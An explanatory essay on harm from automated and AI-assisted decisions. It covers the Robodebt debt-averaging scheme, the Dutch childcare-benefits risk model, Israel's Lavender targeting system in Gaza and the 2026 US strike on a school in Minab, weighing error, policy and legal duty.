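Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would usually contact the recipient and seek records from employers. Officers seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Robodebt removed the search for other evidence. Recipients received a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy, then a demand for the money if they did not disprove it.

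LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* points out that this moved the burden of proof from the government to the recipient. Some of the alleged debts dated from the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips several years old. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond, far more than had been budgeted for. The department could not distinguish people who had moved house and never seen the letter from people with something to hide.

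In practice, the averaging rule determined the outcome for anyone who failed to answer. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, restored a manual step in early 2017, but staff could still use averaging. Over the three financial years from 2017–18, between 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations involved averaging. A manual step does little good if the person carrying it out applies the same wrong formula. Automation mattered mainly because it let the department apply the formula to far more people than its officers could have investigated.

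### Scale and cost

LSJ reported that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. The government had budgeted to save A$4.77 billion by 2021–22. It saved an estimated A$406 million but spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up, a net loss of about A$565 million.

In 2017, the benefits agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville of Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Two mothers told the public inquiry about sons who had been caught up in the scheme and died by suicide. The inquiry was confident that there had been other such deaths, though nobody could count them reliably.

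In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected unlawfully and to add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that A$1.76 billion in debts was forgiven and that the class action covered about 450,000 people. In September 2025 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further A$475 million for harm to "hundreds of thousands of vulnerable Australians" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The Federal Court approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

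### Who knew before the launch

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reconstructed what officials knew. The compliance branch of Human Services came up with the idea and argued in an internal paper in June 2014 that the law already allowed averaging, but the section it cited permits averaging only in specific circumstances. The officials who developed the proposal were not lawyers, and the Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the proposal was unlawful.

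Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that a debt calculated under the plan "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services also compared averaging with manual calculation and found that the two gave different amounts in just over 95 per cent of cases. Some differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95 per cent of the debts were false, but it was a clear warning that the method was inaccurate.

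In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, authorised the departments to develop the proposal. The brief he signed indicated that the proposal would need a change in the law. A week later Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. He removed the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet paper and added a statement that the way the government assessed income would not change. Cabinet's budget committee approved the plan on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell had intended all along to make averaging central to the scheme and had deliberately misled his colleagues.

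### Warnings while the scheme ran

Press criticism grew in late 2016, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice. It then sent the advice with a new opinion defending averaging and an explanation that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission later found that explanation false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, relying heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services, who had not seen the 2014 advice.

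Officials went on to receive several more warnings, listed here from the Attorney-General's Department summary.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, rules that averaged tax data cannot prove a debt | Human Services neither appeals nor changes the scheme |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticises the scheme at a legal conference | The head of Human Services receives a summary that evening but takes no further action |
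| August 2018 | A private law firm sends Social Services draft advice on whether averaging is lawful | Nobody finalises the advice or briefs the minister |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that Madeleine Masterton, who is suing over her debt, has good prospects | Human Services takes five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law | The minister learns of it five weeks later |

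The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not cite Carney's ruling. The government also avoided a court ruling on the central question. It recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her lawsuit. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, it consented to orders after accepting that averaged tax data alone could not lawfully establish her debt, according to BTW Media. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging.

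### Two inquiries, two standards

Holmes called the affair a saga of "venality, incompetence and cowardice", QLS Proctor reported. She found a rushed project and little interest in whether it was legal, but also dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which initially declined to investigate. The commission reconsidered after complaints and after an inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. It published its conclusions in March 2026.

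It found that Withnell and Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson's corrupt conduct was misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services until September 2017. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the other investigations recommended in the sealed chapter are also complete.

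The two inquiries disagree most sharply about the senior officials. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet paper was misleading and stayed silent. It also held her responsible for stopping consultants at PricewaterhouseCoopers from delivering a critical report. The anti-corruption investigators thought it more likely that her deputy, Malisa Golightly, had stopped the report without involving her. They pointed out that Campbell had commissioned the consultants and let the minister see a presentation that was just as critical.

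The Royal Commission held that Morrison should have asked why a plan that needed a new law in February no longer needed one in March. The later investigation accepted his evidence that he had noticed no relevant inconsistency. The plan was one of 51 in a single budget submission, he was not a lawyer, and the heads of both departments had vouched for the paper. The investigators added that officials would probably have reassured him if he had asked.

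That last argument is weaker than the others, because a minister has a duty to ask even if his officials would have answered badly. But the investigators had to decide whether he was dishonest, and a busy minister's trust in a certified document is poor evidence of that. Clearing someone of corruption does not rule out negligence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and noted that serious maladministration is not necessarily corrupt.

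### When the error became something worse

The officials' best defence is that they sincerely thought averaging was lawful. Human Services had long used it as a last resort, and recipients had a chance to correct the figures. Both inquiries accepted that the two compliance officials who developed the plan saw no difference in principle between the old practice and the new one. The anti-corruption investigators suspected that Withnell may have shared this view. If so, he believed the method was legal when he lied about it. The investigators attributed his conduct largely to exhaustion and relentless pressure from Golightly.

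The defence also had some support from outside the departments. Not all tribunal members rejected averaging, and later ministers could point to the Ombudsman's report. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement, said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that this was different from proving they knew the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He wrote this before the Royal Commission gathered its evidence, but the anti-corruption investigators quoted him with approval five years later.

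The law ranks fault from accident through negligence and recklessness to intention. Officials were probably negligent when they proposed a large change to debt collection in the June 2014 paper without asking a lawyer. By early 2015 the department had the legal warning and the results of its own comparison, so the department, at least, was reckless to go ahead. Recklessness is harder to prove against any one official because knowledge was spread among many people.

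By early 2017, the scheme was no longer plausibly an innocent mistake. The Royal Commission identified this as the time when the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent". Anyone who understood the calculation could see that it would produce debts for some people who owed nothing. The pilot had shown how many people never replied, which weakened any hope that those wrongly charged would come forward. Concealing legal advice from an investigator is knowing wrongdoing, even if the person concealing it thinks the advice is mistaken.

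The Royal Commission found that Stuart Robert, the minister in 2019, had publicly defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. He said that Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend government programs. Holmes rejected this argument because nothing compels a minister to make statements he knows to be false. But by his own record, Robert ordered the department to stop using averaging within ten days of learning of the Solicitor-General's opinion.

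The government wanted savings, and the projected savings depended on averaging. None of this shows that anybody wanted innocent people to pay. To find malicious intent, an inquiry would have to show that a particular person knew the debts were false and accepted them as a way to raise money.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, often demanding a whole year's payments because of a small paperwork mistake. From 2013 it chose which applications to check using a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases and took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. The model helped decide whom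 officials would investigate, whereas Robodebt calculated the debts themselves. Harsh rules and unfounded suspicions of fraud caused much of the remaining harm. Dutch officials had more legal support than those running Robodebt, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. But they too received an internal warning, in a 2017 memo by the legal adviser Sandra Palmen, who told her superiors that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The model was also harder to check than Robodebt's formula. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australian agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert could have found the flaw in Robodebt's averaging with simple arithmetic, but finding bias in a learned risk score also requires the data and a comparison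 of the model's results for different groups.

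## Lavender in Gaza: harm from error and harm from chosen settings

According to six Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military chose whom to bomb in Gaza using a system called Lavender, which relied on the same basic technique as the Dutch risk-scoring model. All six had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described the system anonymously in *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) appeared at the same time but drew on the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their account.

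The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. In earlier wars, the Israeli military had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff had researched each one by hand. In this war, the officers said, the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israeli intelligence didn't know who many of the junior ones were.

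### From a score to a strike

If the officers are right, Lavender is AI and not simple automation, because it learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gives examples of traits that such a machine could use. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, though civilians in a war zone also change phones and addresses.

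People chose the score above which Lavender listed someone as a potential target. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 names. Some two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and judged that 90 per cent had a real link to Hamas. After that, the officers said, the military told them to treat a name on the list much like an order and did not require them to examine the evidence behind it.

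One senior officer, identified only as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the target was a man. The armed wings were thought to have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could catch cases where a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not cases where he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

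Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home. Another program estimated how many civilians were inside. Two officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant, and the limit for a senior commander sometimes exceeded 100. Three said the military used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive guided bombs.

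### The military's account

The Israeli military rejected most of this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

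Much of this could be true even if the officers' testimony is accurate, because an army can require checks that some of its units skip. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

It is harder to accept the denial that any system predicts who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. +972 Magazine obtained the slides and footage of the lecture, so his account is better evidence than anonymous testimony.

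### What later reporting confirmed and corrected

The best checks on the story came in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and a review of dozens of military records. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Most of these people were also anonymous, and some may have been among the original six.

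The limit on civilian deaths now has the strongest support. Kingsley describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The newspaper verified the orders with officers who knew their content. Previously, officers could carry out many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached 10. A second order capped the number of civilians endangered at 500 per day, but the military dropped this cap two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack and said they remained lawful.

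Three people confirmed Lavender's scoring to The Washington Post. Kingsley describes Lavender more modestly, as one of several long-standing databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Six officers told the newspaper that these databases sometimes contained outdated information.

The figure of 20 seconds is wrong, or at least applies only to some officers. The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that mainly finds buildings and other military sites, took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target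 was male. Kingsley also found that checks varied between units, and three officers said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that an intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by other software, which mistranslated Arabic into Hebrew. The military said its AI tools produced more targets faster without losing accuracy.

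In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported figures from a classified list of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active militants. By May 2025 the military believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, while Gaza's health ministry counted 53,000 deaths in all. The difference is 44,100 people, or 83 per cent of the deaths. The true civilian share could be lower, because the list omits fighters whom the military killed but could not name, or higher, because the ministry probably missed many deaths. The military did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

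The 83 per cent figure covers the whole war, including ground fighting, and does not separate people the military misidentified from people who died near a real militant, so it cannot measure Lavender's accuracy.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake. The 10 per cent figure comes from anonymous officers who described an internal check that the military has never published. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000.

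Even if the check was sound, a sample of several hundred gives only a rough estimate. With 400 names, for example, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which would put the number of wrong names between roughly 2,600 and 4,800.

The threshold matters more. B. said the number of names kept changing with "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants. If, for example, 10 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring names were wrong and 30 per cent of the next 17,000, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent. The published accounts do not give the threshold in use when staff drew their sample, so the sample's 10 per cent error rate may not hold for the longest version of the list.

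The length of the list doesn't show whether it was accurate. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, well below the 37,000 on the list. But Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, and the military's later list covering both groups was even longer.

The base-rate effect seen with Patriot applies here too. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, it would have misclassified only one in 600 of Gaza's other residents.

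Nobody has published how many people on the list the military attacked, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths either. The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. They said the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, but one said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said the military added everyone on the list to its tracking software a few weeks later.

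### Three sources of civilian deaths

If the officers are right, some people died because Lavender misidentified them as militants. It sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Marking such a person was a competence failure if nobody wanted them on the list.

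The military decided to use the list even though it had measured the error rate and, by the officers' account, knew that its brief checks would not find the mistakes. One officer said that errors were "treated statistically". The categories in the *Model Penal Code* are useful here, although the code does not govern war. Approving one strike with a known one-in-ten chance of having the wrong man is reckless unless something justifies the risk. Approving thousands of such strikes makes it practically certain that some will hit the wrong man, which is closer to acting knowingly.

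Other civilians died because they were near a target whom Lavender had identified correctly, so greater accuracy would not have saved them. The law of war permits such deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage commanders expect, so a limit above zero is not in itself a crime. But lawyers who spoke to The Guardian objected to setting one limit for a whole class of targets. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, said 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in one strike and clearly not in another.

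Other people became targets because somebody lowered the threshold, in which case the software did what it was set to do. B. said that commanders shouted for more targets, and that on days without enough of them, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Under a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to mark civil defence staff and police officers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data had included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways.

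The limit on bystander deaths can matter much more than the error rate. If 100 strikes each kill the marked person, and 10 of those people were marked by mistake, the errors account for 10 deaths. No published record gives the average number of bystanders killed per strike, so any figure for them is only illustrative.

| Bystanders killed per strike | Civilians killed in the 10 mistaken strikes | Bystanders killed in the 90 correct strikes | Share of civilian deaths that perfect identification would prevent |
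|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| 5 | 60 | 450 | 12% |
| 20 | 210 | 1,800 | 10% |

If each strike kills at least one bystander on average, more than four-fifths of the civilian deaths come from strikes on correctly identified targets. Perfect identification might have saved fewer people than the table suggests, because officers under pressure to keep up the pace could have replaced each rejected name with another.

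Some bystanders died because of a different error. To save time, officers often estimated how many people were in a building by multiplying its number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood's population that seemed to remain, judging by phone use. Kingsley describes a house near Gaza City that the military hit in November 2023 while aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If 80 per cent of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have predicted about three people. There were 52 people sheltering inside, and two survivors counted at least 42 dead. That month, senior American officers began warning their Israeli counterparts that the model was dangerously inaccurate.

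### Did the machine fail, or did it carry out a policy?

One explanation is that Lavender made mistakes and hurried officers trusted it too much, a case of automation bias. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The testimony about poorly trained soldiers and skipped checks is also consistent with this explanation. If so, better data and slower reviews would have prevented much of the harm.

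The other explanation is that the system did roughly what commanders wanted and supplied targets quickly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but warns that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war.

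Policy clearly explains the deaths of bystanders better than error does. The officers say Lavender's list won general approval only after commanders had issued the order of 7 October. The limit would also have allowed the same number of deaths around a target that a person had chosen. But software greatly increased the number of targets, and a permissive limit does far more damage when there are more targets to strike. The Israeli military's former chief of staff said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, whereas the Gospel produced 100 a day.

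The evidence on misidentified people is more mixed. Some officers defended the system, and B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that angry and exhausted people would have made more mistakes at the same speed, but nobody has published a comparison. The army needed that speed because it had decided to pursue every junior militant.

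A high limit does not prove malicious intent. A commander who accepts 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a fighter knows that civilians will die, but their deaths are not his means of killing the fighter. But one officer thought the policy had "an element of revenge", though nobody had told the officer that revenge was the aim. In a leaked recording broadcast in August 2025, Aharon Haliva, a former head of military intelligence, said that 50 Palestinians must die for every Israeli killed on 7 October, and that it did not matter if they were children. The remark is evidence of his attitude but does not establish why the military chose its limits.

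The military's records could settle much of this. If one name in ten was wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected about one in ten, so a log showing that they rejected almost nobody except women would confirm that they approved names with little scrutiny. Dated records of the threshold would show whether commanders raised it when they learned of mistakes, as people trying to fix a fault would, or lowered it when they ran short of targets. Strike files would show whether officers weighed each case or applied the same number every time.

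Officers told +972 Magazine that, to save time, the military had stopped checking how many people died in each strike on a junior target. The military may therefore not know whom it killed in many strikes.

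## The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The public evidence points first to an outdated database, which still listed the building as part of a naval base about ten years after it had become a school. The US military was also using AI to help choose targets on a larger scale than ever before, and many people suspected that the software had picked the school. How much AI added to the database error is still in dispute.

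### The attack and the death toll

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, reconstructs the morning from press reports. Between 170 and 264 pupils were present when the first Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, hit the school. The principal reportedly moved children into an interior prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. A second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed close by. An interviewee in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) said that the principals and teachers had stayed to get the children out and that most of them died.

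Accounts differ on the timing of the strikes. Just Security puts all three impacts between about 10:00 and 10:45, while others describe a second attack about three hours after the first. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour and needs about 27 minutes to cover 400 kilometres, so if the impacts came minutes apart, the later missiles were probably in the air when the first one hit. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight, but somebody would have had to see the damage and recognise the mistake almost at once. If hours passed, the military had time to look at what it had hit before it attacked again.

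There is little doubt that the United States carried out the strike. It is the only country in this war known to use Tomahawks, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of one hitting the naval base next door on the same day. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility, according to an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

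The number of deaths depends on who counted.

| Deaths | Whose count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 children | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev |
| 157, including 123 children | Independent investigators | Shalev |
| 168 | Iranian authorities | Amnesty International |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities, speaking to The New York Times | Human Rights Watch |

The two lower figures are more reliable, because they are more detailed and differ by only one death. The UN investigators who reported in September also attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day. They placed 22 of those deaths in another city, Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The prosecutor listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. That makes 155, and another breakdown includes a fetus as the 156th.

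Officials were less careful with their early numbers. On 3 March Iran's judiciary announced that at least 110 pupils had died, then listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. By that count most of the dead children were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the US military's main software for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data in one program, where staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, help rank them and help match each to a weapon. Planning that once took hours or days now takes minutes.

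Maven is a decision-support system, so a human commander formally decides what to hit. Some of it is ordinary software that stores and displays records, and some is AI, including large language models that scan and summarise documents. One of these models was Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

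American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's rate averages one target every 86 seconds.

Reports of how many targets AI suggested are hard to interpret, because "suggesting" a target can mean finding a missile launcher that nobody knew about or moving a building up a list that analysts drew up decades ago. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day to Claude. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving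 targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been on a list that Central Command had compiled over many years.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Satellite images confirm the separation. The school also had an online presence for years, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

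The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that entry to set the coordinates for the strike and did not check it against current images or intelligence.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

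The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the building was separated from the base. They should therefore have shown the fence and the new entrances, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle and say that a reviewer without an earlier image to compare had little reason to doubt the label, but the analyst in 2019 did notice the changes.

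The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that colleagues had routinely warned senior staff about records nobody had reviewed for years. DIA rules required a fresh check of fully developed targets every three to five years. By the analyst's account, which Woodcock and Dorsey relay, the agency's leaders knew the data was ageing and considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

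Target vetting offered another chance to catch the mistake. In this optional step in American doctrine, specialists check the intelligence behind a proposed target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting.

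### Human error or reliance on AI

O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had yet to release the findings of its inquiry. The Pentagon began the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. Because the findings remain unpublished, most of what is known about the causes comes from leaks, retired officials and outside analysis.

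Critics blamed AI within days of the strike, but former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists were at fault. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told reporters that an AI-assisted mapping tool was unlikely to have caused the error. This account fits the fact that the database entry was wrong years before anyone connected a language model to Maven. It is less convincing as a complete defence of the software, because if AI could have found the school so easily, the military either did not use it to check or did not act on what it found.

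Later reports gave AI a larger role. O'Connor writes that several media reports, citing US officials, blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. In July PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. In September PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that the US government had known within hours that its own forces were responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in the story, so its accounts need confirmation from the original reports or the inquiry.

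These explanations are compatible. Just Security suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the old error. If the software took in the DIA's label without verifying it, a decade-old mistake would have looked to planners like fresh analysis. Woodcock and Dorsey argue more broadly that such systems encourage automation bias and remove the pauses in which people might question a target. The mechanism is plausible, but neither article establishes that AI handled the school's entry in a way that changed the outcome. A bad record can lead to a deadly strike even without AI, as in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

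The argument from speed is also weaker for Minab than for targets found during the fighting, because the base could not move and the attackers chose the day. Fifty analysts could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 fixed targets in ten hours. The Pentagon could surely have done that before starting a war, though it may have lacked the right people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career and said that he could barely fill such jobs even in 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

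Scale also makes mistakes more likely, as it did with Patriot and Lavender. Suppose one record in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong target among 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If one record in 200 is wrong, the chance exceeds 99 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and a strike on a wrong target does not always kill anyone. But a military that uses software to strike many more sites from the same database needs better records just to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

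Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He thinks the choice between human and machine is the wrong thing to argue about. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same errors faster. He said militaries rarely get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. A check after the strike would have come too late for the children in Minab, but a military that had studied its earlier mistakes might have built one into the planning. Some targeting experts now propose such a check, an automatic comparison of each target with public maps.

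The Pentagon had also been cutting the staff and offices responsible for reducing civilian harm. A legal commentary in Lawfare urged investigators to consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's moves to dismantle them had helped make the attack possible. The connection is plausible but unproven. The bad entry and the unread note both predate his tenure, so the cuts did not create the mistake, though they could have removed a chance to catch it.

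| Possible cause | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated military label on the school | Established | Satellite images and consistent accounts of the preliminary inquiry |
| The note of 2019 in an unconnected tool | Reported | A press investigation; the DIA did not directly address the flaws |
| Commanders bypassing warnings about old data | Reported | CNN's account, not confirmed by a published inquiry |
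| AI mistaking the school for a military site | Disputed | Officials called a role for AI unlikely |
| Reliance on AI and speed weakening human checks | Disputed | Later leaks and expert argument, against the accounts given in March |
| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | Effect unproven | Nothing public links the cuts to the review of this target |

### The duty to check a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires anyone who plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never joined the treaty, but lawyers widely accept this rule as customary law that binds all states. Under another article, an attacker who is unsure whether a school or similar building is civilian must presume that it is.

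What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew that believes it is under attack, as the Patriot crew did, may be able to check very little. The planners of the Minab strike had far more time, and commercial satellite images showed the school. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the rule with their use of a record that was years out of date.

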